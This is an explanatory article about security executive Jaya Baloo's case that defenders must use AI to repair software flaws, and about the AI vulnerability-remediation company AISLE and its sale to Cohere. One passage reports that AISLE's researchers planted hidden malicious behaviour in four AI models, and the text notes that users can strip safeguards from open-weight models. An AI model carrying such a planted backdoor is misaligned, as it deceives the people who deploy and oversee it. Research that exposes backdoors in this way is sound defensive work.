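# Jaya Baloo's case for AI in cyber defence, and the company AISLE

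## Who Jaya Baloo is and how AISLE was founded

Jaya Baloo is a security executive who argues that defenders of computer systems must use artificial intelligence to find and repair software flaws, because attackers will use it to find and exploit the same flaws. She led security at the Dutch telecoms operator KPN, then the Czech antivirus maker Avast, then the American security firm Rapid7. She founded AISLE with Ondrej Vlcek, formerly Avast's chief executive, and the AI researcher Stanislav Fort. The company's software looks for flaws in other software and writes repairs for them. AISLE worked in secret until October 2025. The Canadian AI company Cohere bought it in November 2026.

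Baloo was chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, at all three earlier companies. A CISO answers for flaws in all the software the organisation runs, but other people wrote most of it and others have to change it. Her case for AI grew out of that position.

### One vulnerability, from discovery to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do harm. Suppose a researcher finds one in Apache Tomcat, a free program that many companies use to run Java web applications. The flaw lets a stranger run commands on the server by sending a request worded in a certain way. Tomcat is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse its code. Its maintainers look after the project and decide which reports and fixes to accept. Until they learn of the flaw, it has no fix and is called a zero-day. When the researcher reports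 it, they have to judge whether the report is right. If it is, they write a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) and release a new version.

The flaw also gets a CVE, a public identifier for one confirmed vulnerability. Rapid7 (2018) recalled that in 1999, anyone who asked whether a product could detect "that buffer overflow in Windows NT" was likely to hear "Which one?", because organisations and products had no shared way of telling one flaw from another. The CVE project published 894 vulnerabilities in its first year. In 2024 researchers found more than 40,000, according to *Accelerating to Zero*, the post in which Vlcek introduced AISLE.

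For a company that runs Tomcat, the delays start around this point. Baloo went through them in September 2026 on the podcast Open Source Security, beginning with the gap between the day a vulnerability becomes known and the day the company's tools can detect it. Companies search for known vulnerabilities with scanners, many of which compare the software on each machine with a catalogue of flaws. Tenable, which sells scanners, explains in its blog post *Why the approaching flood of vulnerabilities changes everything* that most tools effectively miss a CVE entry that lacks a severity score, a list of affected products or a classification of the flaw. The US standards agency NIST adds these details. In 2025 it did so for a record 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were a third higher than in the same quarter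 of 2025.

Once the scanner reports the Tomcat flaw, someone has to work out whether the report is true and how urgent it is, which security teams call triage. The scanner may have read the version number correctly, but if the dangerous feature is switched off, the server isn't vulnerable to that flaw. The report is then a false positive, and an analyst has spent part of a day finding that out.

If the flaw is real, the security team usually ends up arguing with the team that runs the application, which will want to know whether the danger is serious, what it should change, and whether the new Tomcat will break something that customers rely on. A company that bought the application from a supplier may have to wait for the supplier to fix it. If the flaw is in an open-source component that its maintainer has abandoned, there may be nobody to fix it. After all this, engineers still have to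 install the new version on a test system, check that the application still works, and book a time to replace the old one.

Remediation covers all of this work, from confirming a vulnerability to installing a tested patch. Vlcek defined it more narrowly in SecurityWeek's *AISLE Emerges From Stealth With AI-Based Reasoning System to Remediate Vulnerabilities*, as writing the patch, testing it and pushing the change to Git, the system where developers keep their code. A patch in Git protects no one until somebody installs it on the running machines, so the difference matters whenever a vendor quotes a remediation time.

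According to Vlcek, organisations take 45 days on average to fix even a critical vulnerability. That delay is enough to create a backlog of known but unfixed vulnerabilities. If a company had 100 new vulnerabilities to deal with every week and fixed 100 a week, with each fix taking 45 days, it would still have about 640 open at any moment. If it fixed only 80 a week, the backlog would grow by 20 a week, or more than a thousand a year, and triaging the same 80 faster would not shrink it.

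In its launch announcement, AISLE (2025) said that defenders face backlogs of hundreds of thousands to millions of vulnerabilities. The company has a commercial interest in a high figure, and counting practices inflate it, since one flawed library on a thousand servers can appear as a thousand entries. But even a much smaller backlog would be far more than a security team could debate case by case.

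### The scanner that Baloo did not want

Baloo told Open Source Security that when she was at KPN, she was convinced the world would end because of a Tomcat vulnerability that nobody had bothered to fix. She did not name the flaw and was half joking, but her complaint was serious. She called it a software engineering problem more than a cybersecurity one, and pointed to an xkcd comic, evidently the well-known one in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small block maintained by a single volunteer. An enterprise can fix the code its own engineers wrote, but much of the rest is open source, which she said enterprises usually cannot or will not fix.

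So the founders' original idea was to use AI on remediation. They thought it could shorten the entire chain: the wait for detection, the triage, the discussion of what to change, and the check that the change breaks nothing else. Finding new vulnerabilities was not the aim. It was Fort who proposed it, having listened to Baloo grumble about the quality of existing scanners, and she told him, "dude, we don't need another scanner." CISOs, she explained on the podcast, were fed up with tools that added issues to a backlog they already could not clear. (She had some standing to complain: Rapid7, her last employer before AISLE, sells scanners.)

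Fort built one anyway. Baloo said it produced fewer false positives than the tools she knew and also found real flaws that the other scanners had missed, known as false negatives. She said this terrified her, which is understandable, because a CISO with a huge backlog at least believes the list is roughly complete, and the tool's findings were evidence that it was not.

The story rests on Baloo's own account, which she gave about two years later to a host who plainly admired the company. The launch documents fit it fairly well. AISLE put the backlog in the headline of its first announcement and offered faster remediation as its main product, as one would expect of a company that began with repair. But Vlcek's post shows that he already credited the analyser with finding more than 100 new vulnerabilities in its first few weeks, in foundational software such as the Linux kernel. The scanner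 had therefore become a large part of the business before the public launch. Baloo's objection still held, since every true finding is one more item for somebody to fix. She ended the interview by insisting that the company had built its system "to fix things, not to break things".

Her worry about open source also shaped whom AISLE would charge. Enterprises would pay for scans of their own code, while maintainers could apply to have the company scan their projects and report what it found. Baloo described this as a way to give something back and to help enterprises too, because they build on the same open-source components. She also acknowledged that it helped AISLE, because maintainers had no reason to flatter the company and could independently judge whether its findings were real.

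### Founders, backers and mission

Vlcek became AISLE's chief executive. He had spent more than two decades in the security industry, led Avast through its $8.6 billion acquisition, and served as president of Gen Digital, the group formed by that deal. Baloo, whom he knew from Avast, became chief operating officer, and by September 2026 she was also AISLE's CISO. Fort became chief scientist. He has a doctorate from Stanford and became known for his research on adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make an AI model fail. He had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability AI. Baloo described the result as an AI lab plus cybersecurity skills.

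Reports disagree about when AISLE was founded. Cohere gave the year as 2024 when it announced its purchase of the company, but BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026) gave it as 2025. They probably differ because AISLE worked in secret for a year before its official launch in 2025, as the Czech technology reporter Brejlová describes in *Ondřej Vlček znovu oficiálně ve světové kybernetické lize*.

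AISLE announced that launch from San Francisco and Prague on 16 October 2025. It presented its product as the first "AI-native" cyber reasoning system. A cyber reasoning system is software that finds, checks and repairs vulnerabilities with little human help. SecurityWeek traced the term to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for such systems that the US military research agency DARPA held in 2016, so AISLE's claim to be first can only rest on its system being "AI-native".

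The announcement named four angel investors, who put in their own money: Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google; Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models; Olivier Pomel, chief executive of the monitoring company Datadog; and Aparna Chennapragada, chief product officer at Microsoft. Vlcek's post named two more backers, the Google DeepMind researcher Ian Goodfellow and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The list is impressive for a company that had almost no public record at the time, but it is better evidence of the founders' standing than of how well the product worked.

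AISLE stayed small. Baloo said in September 2026 that it had about 50 people, some 95% of them in engineering, and that one person did all the marketing.

AISLE's stated mission was zero backlog and zero exploitable vulnerabilities. Only the first goal is measurable. A company can count its backlog and see whether it reaches zero, but no test could confirm that a piece of software has no exploitable vulnerabilities left, because some may not have been found. A customer therefore could not hold AISLE to the second goal, though it makes sense as a direction to work in.

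### The sale to Cohere

On 15 October 2026, almost exactly a year after the launch, Cohere announced that it had signed a letter of intent, a preliminary agreement, to buy AISLE. Cohere is based in Toronto and develops AI models for businesses and governments. Brejlová reported in *Kanadský globální hráč dokončil akvizici českého startupu Aisle* that Vlcek announced the completed purchase on LinkedIn on 10 November. The same day, AISLE told its customers that it would serve them as Cohere Cyber from then on. Cohere published its own notice on 13 November.

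Neither notice gave a price, and Scott (2026), in *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues*, confirmed that Cohere had not disclosed the terms. The Czech business journalist Mareš (2026), in *Nechtěli jsme to hned prodat, ale tahle šance se neopakuje*, called the deal a billion-scale transaction. In a Czech newspaper, that could mean billions of crowns or of dollars, a roughly twentyfold difference, so the price remains unclear.

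Cohere's reasons centred on what it calls sovereign AI, meaning systems that customers can run under their own control, on their own machines and even on networks with no outside connection. Cohere argued that security was becoming a condition for adopting AI in such settings. *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (McLauchlan, 2026) quotes a post by Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang, who wrote that many defenders had to choose between securing their systems and exposing their intellectual property to a provider whose promise to retain no data was only for show.

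Cohere also had a research motive. It expected a model and the specialised system around it to improve each other, and it saw security problems as useful for evaluating and improving future models because they are hard but have checkable answers.

Vlcek said that the companies first came into contact through work with a customer, and that the two teams gradually found their technologies complementary. Brejlová reported that he thought the merger would let AISLE pursue its mission on a much larger scale, and that he now described that mission as protecting democratic societies from AI-driven cyberattacks. He told Mareš that the founders had not meant to sell so soon but that the chance would not come again. He also told him that he did not quite regard the sale as an exit, since he was staying. He had earlier said he had no doubt that AISLE would become a unicorn, a start-up worth more than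 a billion dollars.

Baloo has given no comparable public account of why she favoured the deal, but her September interview includes a possible motive. She worried about relying on a handful of AI providers and about a world split between American and Chinese models. Cohere, a Canadian company then joining forces with the German firm Aleph Alpha, offered an alternative to both. She did not regard its models as safe by default, however. In the same interview, she said AISLE's researchers had planted hidden malicious behaviour in four models, including Cohere's North Mini.

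An AISLE spokesperson told McLauchlan that all of the company's roughly 50 full-time employees would move to Cohere, though Brejlová wrote that most of the team would. AISLE's Prague office is to become Cohere's global centre for AI security. Vlcek heads Cohere Cyber as senior vice-president. Fort is vice-president for AI security and works on both model training and security research at Cohere.

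Baloo is now chief information security officer at Cohere, a company of more than 800 people. She did the same kind of work at KPN. Brejlová reported that she also became Cohere's chief information officer, the executive who runs a company's internal technology, but Cohere mentioned only the security post. The product she helped to start now belongs to Vlcek's division.

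## Why Baloo says defenders must use AI

Baloo set out most of her argument in June 2026, in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. The interview was about who should have access to AI models, so the wider argument comes out in pieces, and a podcast from the same month supplies the first of them. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI gives a strong advantage to whoever can find and exploit new vulnerabilities at scale.
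2. Defenders lack people and time more than they lack knowledge.
3. AI can relieve that shortage.
4. The faster side will therefore win, and for defenders that mostly means repairing flaws faster.

The password-manager company 1Password produces the podcast. Lewis (2026), in *Why risk acceptance isn’t a viable option, with Jaya Baloo*, quotes Baloo as saying that AI "introduces this asymmetry in terms of attacker-defender advantage". She said the advantage would go strongly to attackers if they could find and exploit new flaws, potentially at scale and autonomously. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. Google thinks it may have stopped a wide-scale attack. One case is enough to show that attackers can do this, but it is not evidence that they do it at scale.

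In support of the second premise, Baloo told Help Net Security that cybersecurity suffers from "an abundance of known problems and a shortage of human capacity". Most CISOs with a backlog would agree. She then said that AI had been proven exceptionally good at relieving such shortages, but offered no proof. AISLE sold AI for this purpose, so she was recommending her own company's product. The premise may still be true, but it needs better support than her word.

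Baloo's fourth premise is that the winner in five years will be the fastest and "not necessarily the smartest", because raw intelligence from AI models will be a commodity. Since 2012 she has reported average response times for vulnerabilities and incidents to company boards. She used to count them in days and weeks but now thinks in minutes, and cites the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws.

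### Forty-five days against five

Vlcek had already said at AISLE's launch that fixing a critical vulnerability takes 45 days on average, while attackers need five days to exploit one. He gave no source for either figure, and neither did SecurityWeek when it repeated them.

The origin of the 45-day figure is unclear. The five-day figure very probably comes from a study that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published in October 2024. According to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and then to five in 2023. The five-day figure was about two years old when AISLE used it.

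Readers of the launch post would also misunderstand what Mandiant's average measures. Mandiant studied 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains that the average covers the time before or after the release of a patch, and that attackers had used 97 of the 138 as zero-days. Vlcek's 45 days are an average for critical vulnerabilities in general, many of which no attacker is known to have used, so subtracting one number from the other does not show how long a typical critical flaw is open to attack.

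Newer figures look even worse for defenders. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's average time from patch to exploitation as minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, before the patch came out. The typical flaw may still be exploited after its patch. For example, if attackers exploit two flaws ten days after the patch and a third 41 days before it, the average is minus seven. Still, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes exploitation before a patch as routine.

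This complicates Baloo's fourth premise, because a company cannot install a patch that does not exist. Installing a patch quickly once it appears protects those the attackers have not yet reached, but not the first victims. To protect them, a defender has to find the flaw before the attackers do. So the recent figures support Fort's scanner, the tool Baloo at first did not want, at least as well as they support faster repair.

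There is some evidence that faster repair helps too. Abbasi (2026), in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, looked at the most critical vulnerabilities that attackers had used over four years. Manual repair fell behind the attackers in 88% of cases, and attackers had half of the flaws ready for use before a patch existed. But Abbasi also found organisations, 15% by his count, that had patched by the time a flaw entered a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and he credits the way they had organised their repair work. (He was writing for Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management tools and so has an interest much like Baloo's.)

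How much of the delay AI can remove depends on the organisation. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) argues that attackers need only one working route into an organisation, whereas defenders must deal with every system, account and business constraint in it. A modern cloud team may patch in hours, but a team with an old, manually installed application may need months, and a factory may be unable to patch at all without stopping production. A patch that AI writes in ten minutes still waits three weeks if the organisation takes that long to approve changes. For an organisation that buys products it cannot modify, AI "simply creates a more accurate backlog", according to the article.

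That is a good objection to the third premise. AI can relieve a shortage of programmers and analysts, but much of the delay comes from approvals, testing and downtime. The alliance would shorten these, and would also remove routes of attack by isolating old systems and cutting unnecessary connections and privileges. Baloo's advice to CISOs also goes beyond faster repair, and includes faster detection, stronger identity controls and a clearer view of the software that suppliers provide.

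### Gating, and three precedents against it

If defenders must use AI, it matters who has access to it. Gating means restricting who may use an AI model because of what it can do. The best-known case is Mythos, a model line from the American company Anthropic that is strong at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. When Anthropic introduced it in April 2026, only selected organisations could use it. According to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, about fifty organisations had access for the first two months and about 200 later, mostly large companies that run critical services.

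Help Net Security asked Baloo to make the strongest case for gating before arguing against it. Her case was that a capable model can compress years of knowledge into something anyone can use. Elite state hackers already have the skills, so the worry is the much larger group of people who do not. Restrictions will not stop a determined adversary, but they can make attacks harder, slow the spread of the capability and reduce the number of people who can quickly turn a new technique into a weapon. She compared the restrictions to export controls on advanced hardware, which are imperfect but may delay adversaries.

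Baloo replies that attack and defence draw on the same skills. With the Tomcat flaw, for example, an analyst may have to write the malicious request and send it to a test machine to find out whether a stranger could run commands on a company's server. That request is an exploit, so a model that refuses to write it blocks the analyst as well as the attacker.

This shows that gating hurts both sides, but not that it hurts defenders more. Baloo bases that claim on her experience. She said policymakers assume that the two sides start from roughly comparable positions, when defenders are always short of time, people and tools, and attackers seldom have to worry about budgets or procurement. She gave no measurements, but she did give three precedents.

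The first was the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and software makers sold weakened versions abroad. Baloo thinks the controls mainly delayed defenders. Her second was the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. She recalled having to keep offensive security tools off its list, but the members added "intrusion software" in 2013. Security researchers objected that the wording would cover ordinary work on vulnerabilities, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

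The third is the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which government agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw they have found or keep it for their own use. Baloo likes that the decision depends on whether society gains more from disclosure or from secrecy. She wants policymakers to judge AI models in the same way, by considering whether the total benefit to defence outweighs the advantage to attackers.

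Encryption is probably her strongest precedent, but access to a closed AI model is easier to restrict. Anyone with a textbook could program strong encryption, so export controls could not keep it from a capable adversary. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can refuse a customer. The equities process supports asking her question but not necessarily her answer, since agencies that ask it sometimes choose secrecy. A regulator could weigh Mythos the same way and decide to keep it restricted.

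Baloo's case is stronger for the defenders whom gating leaves out. Small firms, public bodies and the small teams behind much open-source software could benefit most from AI, but they usually lack the staff and money that large companies and well-funded agencies can use to make up for a missing tool. Surnow reaches a similar conclusion, and expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks. But she still wants controls on the most capable models. She suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan these firms' systems without handing over the model. That would address much of Baloo's complaint while keeping access to the models restricted, and it resembles the service AISLE sold.

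### How much time gating buys

How long restrictions on access to AI models can work depends partly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot withdraw these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight model in its paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026.

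The institute used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks covering skills such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The attack had 32 steps, involved about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper, with a full-length run of the network attack costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model.

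Baloo advises CISOs to assume that their adversaries have capable models, and to "plan for capability parity rather than capability exclusivity". AISI's result supports her, because an organisation that takes a year to change its defences should not base them on a lead of four to seven months. The same result also supports gating, because defenders with access to the closed models can use the lag to find and repair flaws. AISI itself treats the lag as preparation time. Gating is compatible with Baloo's advice, since it delays attackers and defenders should still plan for the delay to end.

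The four-month delay is short, allowing fewer than three consecutive rounds of repair at 45 days per critical fix. Only organisations with access to Mythos can use that time to search their own code with it. A small firm without access still gains some protection while attackers also lack such a model.

AISI's measurements are limited because its simulated networks had no active defenders. The institute also warned that the lag may not hold for the jump in ability that came with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If open-weight developers take longer to match that jump, gating gives defenders more time than these figures suggest.

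Organisations that already have access face a different risk, which is losing it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers got them back on 1 July, so any security team whose repairs depended on either model went without it for 19 days. The order came as a letter to the company, and Surnow writes that its abruptness forced Anthropic to cut off access broadly. She adds that the government had not clearly justified its criteria.

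Baloo had told Help Net Security that CISOs take it for granted that a handful of leading AI providers will keep supplying them. In September, she said on Open Source Security that people noticed their sudden dependence when Mythos was no longer available. She called this an availability issue and a concentration risk, terms a CISO would use about any critical supplier. The withdrawal of Mythos is good evidence for this part of her case. It also suited AISLE, which could offer customers a system that did not depend on any single model.

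### More flaws, but few that attackers use

If AI already favoured attackers as strongly as the first premise suggests, we should see signs of it in records of real attacks. In November, Loupia (2026) reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had received identifiers since January, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The count comes from VulnCheck, an American company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new vulnerabilities with the help of AI.

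The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities has not grown nearly as fast. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% at its peak in late 2023. The number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number published rose 45%.

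So the number of recorded flaws can double without the danger doubling. About 200 vulnerabilities came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. But a low share of exploited flaws doesn't prove that defenders are safe, because the share falls whenever researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers are as busy as before. If the share stayed at 1.4%, 100,000 published flaws would still include about 1,400 exploited ones. Garrity also cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so it is too early to know whether attacks will increase too.

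He checked separately whether flaws found with AI are more dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. But the count includes only flaws that were reported. It leaves out those that attackers find with AI and keep secret, which are the ones Baloo fears most.

In VulnCheck's data, however, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google, which counts fewer cases, found a steeper rise in attacks, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Exploited zero-days rose only from eight a month to eleven.

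On this evidence, attackers are getting faster and somewhat busier, but AI has not yet given them the runaway advantage that Baloo described as possible. Garrity thinks the danger that makes her argument urgent has been overhyped so far. But he agrees with her about giving defenders wider access to advanced models, which he thinks is more likely to help them than attackers.

### Known problems first

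Baloo shares some of that doubt. She told Lewis that people had raised Mythos to "a level of hype" that did little to help anyone act on the problem. She advised organisations to start with the problems they already know about: machines they have lost track of, backlogs, patchy logging and poor routine maintenance. These problems long predate language models. The June interviews echo an SD Times podcast, *Anthropic's Mythos Project and AI Vulnerabilities (With Jaya Baloo of AISLE)*, which suggested that AI had exposed defenders' difficulties without making them worse.

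VulnCheck's data give her a good reason to start there. About 77% of the vulnerabilities that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026 showed no evidence of exploitation until after the day they were published, so defenders had at least some public warning of most of them. Google's average of minus seven days does not necessarily contradict this, because the two companies count different things. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data were in systems for managing websites, largely WordPress plugins, where keeping software up to date would help many victims.

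The same data fit less well with Baloo's wish to clear the whole backlog. She objects to "risk acceptance", formally agreeing to leave a problem unfixed, because she has seen small unresolved issues build up into serious failures. But attackers use so few published flaws that an organisation with limited staff does better to fix the likely targets first and let the others wait. The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes this approach in its 2026 directive, which recommends patching in as little as three days when, for example, there is evidence of exploitation or the system is exposed to the internet. Clearing everything makes sense only if, with AI, each repair takes very little work, including testing and installation.

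Asked by Help Net Security who would have gained more from AI in five years' time, Baloo said that current momentum favours attackers but that defenders should ultimately come out ahead. She said AI will make phishing, malware and exploits easier to produce, but that its greatest effect will come from fixing problems faster, provided that as many defenders as possible have the tools. She gave no probability for the forecast and no way to test it. One reasonable test would be the response time she has cited to boards since 2012. If organisations still take weeks to respond in 2031, she will have been wrong about the speed of defence, even if the models have improved greatly.

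## How AISLE's system works and how autonomous it is

AI can shorten a company's response time only by doing work that would otherwise have to wait for a person. AISLE's software reads a customer's code, looks for flaws, checks its findings, then writes and tests patches. A person then decides whether to accept each change. AISLE has described most of these steps publicly, but usually in marketing material and seldom in much technical detail.

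AI agents, which are language models that can take a series of actions such as opening files and running tools, do most of the work. Baloo told Open Source Security that AISLE gives its agents different roles and links them in a chain, so that a finding has to pass sceptical analysis and a second examination. The system may open a pull request only after these checks. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that developers can accept or reject.

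### From code to patch

The customer first connects the system to its code repository. AISLE can also import reports from scanners the customer already owns. According to AISLE's *The Sovereign AI Vulnerability Management Platform*, thousands of agents then analyse the code and its external dependencies in parallel.

The system combines this reading with fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. AI picks the parts of the program worth attacking and writes a small test program and some starting inputs for each. Conventional fuzzing tools, which follow fixed rules, then keep varying the inputs and record the crashes. A crash is good evidence of a flaw because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but many flaws never cause one. For example, a program may show one customer another customer's invoices without crashing, and finding that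 flaw requires reading the code.

In February 2026, AISLE published an example of the later steps. Another company's scanner had reported a critical flaw in tar, a component that unpacks archive files. The flaw could let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. It looked urgent because AISLE's agents found working attack code online, with an explanation in Japanese, and a public forecasting score that put the chance of exploitation at 85%.

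An agent then traced how the customer's application used tar. The application relied on a database component, which relied on a build tool, which used tar only to unpack a file from the official Node.js website. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have had to intercept the encrypted connection to the website, take over the website or get the tool pointed at a malicious file. Based on this, a scoring agent gave the flaw a low priority. A human analyst could have reached the same conclusion, but might have needed an afternoon and some knowledge of Japanese to do so.

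Finally, a repair agent proposed upgrading the database component, and the project's tests passed. AISLE said the process took minutes and would take people hours or days. The triage is impressive, but the repair was easy because it didn't require changes to the application's own code. AISLE called the project's test suite "humble", so passing it was weak evidence that the upgrade broke nothing.

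At its launch, AISLE said it would verify fixes against an "AI twin", a continuously updated model of the customer's software, to predict failures and outages before a change went live. It has not explained how the twin works or how often its predictions are right. Its later product page describes checking fixes with the customer's own automated tests and with tests that agents write and run in an isolated environment, but doesn't mention a twin. These tests should catch many mistakes, but an agent that has misunderstood a program may write a bad patch and then a test that the patch passes.

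AISLE has not said which models do which jobs, either. Fort explained in general terms in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that the company combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise. It chooses among them using internal benchmarks, built partly on a private collection of flaws it has found. Baloo called these benchmarks a prime piece of the company's intellectual property. Companies normally keep such things secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from telling how much each stage contributes.

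### "Autonomous", "first" and "in minutes"

AISLE called its system autonomous in its launch announcement and said that people would review and approve what it deployed. On AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, the company advertises "autonomous end-to-end remediation" and promises that no code will change without explicit human approval. At OpenSSL, which maintains a widely used encryption library, maintainers can start a review by tagging AISLE's analyser in a comment. According to AISLE, they then discuss the analyser's suggestion before applying it.

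The system works on its own from the request until a person reviews its proposed patch. That automates a lot of work, and requiring human approval is sensible because a bad patch can take down a service. But organisations still need the approvals and scheduled downtime that already slow many of them. Vlcek's claim that AISLE fixes vulnerabilities "end-to-end" is true only if that means producing a tested patch for someone to approve.

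The claim to have built the first AI-native cyber reasoning system is harder to defend, even leaving aside DARPA's 2016 contest. A second DARPA contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ended in August 2025, two months before AISLE's launch, and its finalists used language models to find and repair flaws. Vlcek's narrower claim, that AISLE's was the first such system "for vulnerability management", is easier to accept because the contest entries were research systems and did not manage a company's backlog of vulnerabilities.

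AISLE's figures for speed vary. The subheading of the launch announcement promised to cut remediation "from weeks to minutes", but its text said "days/minutes". The Amazon listing says remediation falls from more than 45 days to hours, but also that it becomes up to ten times faster, which would cut 45 days to four and a half. The current product page gives an average of four days "in collaborative mode", against an industry standard of 135. At launch, Vlcek put the industry average for critical flaws at 45 days. AISLE does not explain the change, which triples the speed-up implied by the four-day average.

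Four days would still be a great improvement for most companies. But AISLE does not say how many repairs the average covers, which customers they came from, or whether it measures the time until a developer accepts the patch or until somebody installs it. There are no public measurements of remediation time from a named customer. In its account of OpenSSL, AISLE says that remediation became faster but gives no number, and it gives no times in its stories about curl and the software company ProductBoard. AISLE has reported that it helped to ship one fix for NASA's open-source CryptoLib in four days, but that was a published fix, which others still had to install.

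### How many of the findings are false

Baloo told Open Source Security that AISLE had either no false positives or perhaps 1%. The company has published higher figures. In June 2026 it promised a false positive rate under 5%, and its product page now gives a "true positive rate" of 91%. If that means the share of reports that are correct, 9% are wrong. In statistics, the term means the share of real flaws that a tool finds, which would mean AISLE misses 9% of them. The page doesn't specify which meaning applies.

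AISLE also says that it removes more than 95% of noise, which is a different measure. If a scanner reported 20 real flaws and 1,000 false ones, removing 95% of the false reports would still leave 50, more than twice the number of real flaws.

The best outside evidence of the system's accuracy comes from curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. According to AISLE, curl's maintainers judged 29 of its findings in August 2026 and ruled one false, or about 3%. But they judged only the findings AISLE chose to send them. Baloo said the company does not report everything it could, and that it added human checks at first because it was sceptical of its own results. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, praised the accuracy of the findings and the "team of skilled humans" behind them. A customer running the software without that team might see a higher rate of false findings.

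AISLE's *How ProductBoard Reduced Alert Noise By 99.9% and Consolidated Security Tooling* illustrates how useful a low rate could be. ProductBoard's four-person security team faced 30,000 alerts and now gets six a day that need action, which four people can handle. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 30,000 appears to be a backlog, while six a day comes to about 2,200 a year. AISLE also doesn't say whether anyone checked the discarded alerts for real flaws.

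### Snapshot

For organisations that are not allowed to send their code to an outside service, AISLE (2026) introduced Snapshot in June, a version that runs inside the customer's own private cloud or data centre, or on a network with no outside connection. It can use models the customer already has or AISLE's own. AISLE says it removes the software completely when the job is over.

Like other scanners, Snapshot finds and ranks flaws but does not repair them, so a customer who buys only Snapshot gets the longer backlog that Baloo complained about as a CISO. AISLE presumably hopes that such customers will go on to buy the full platform, which writes patches and can also run on their own machines.

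The company charges a flat price and says Snapshot is about ten times as cost-efficient as models such as Mythos. The Next Web pointed out that nobody had independently verified the claim or the false-positive rate, and that the costs were hard to compare because Mythos was not commercially available.

### The system or the model

Snapshot makes sense only if customers can get good results without the most advanced models. Fort has argued that they can, because the harness matters more than the model. A harness is the software around an AI model that feeds it code, gives it tools and checks its answers.

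On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that it is a mistake to use one expensive model for everything. He divided the work into searching a codebase, recognising a flaw, checking it, writing a patch and, sometimes, building an exploit. Models that do well at one of these tasks may do badly at another, and cheap models can read far more code for the same money. He noted that even Anthropic relied on a harness, which ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws and had Mythos start with the highest-ranked.

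Fort tested the argument on flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos. The most prominent was in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Its file-sharing service copied a credential from an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that the credential would fit. An attacker could use this 17-year-old flaw to take over the machine.

He showed eight models the one faulty function and told them that it handled credentials from the network and that the sender controlled their length. Each model had one attempt and no tools. A model succeeded if it noticed that the credential could overflow the space reserved for it, and all eight did: GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B from Google, Codestral 2508, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek R1. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later described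 them all as small, open-weight models. That description does not fit them all, since Google does not release Gemini's parameters and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion.

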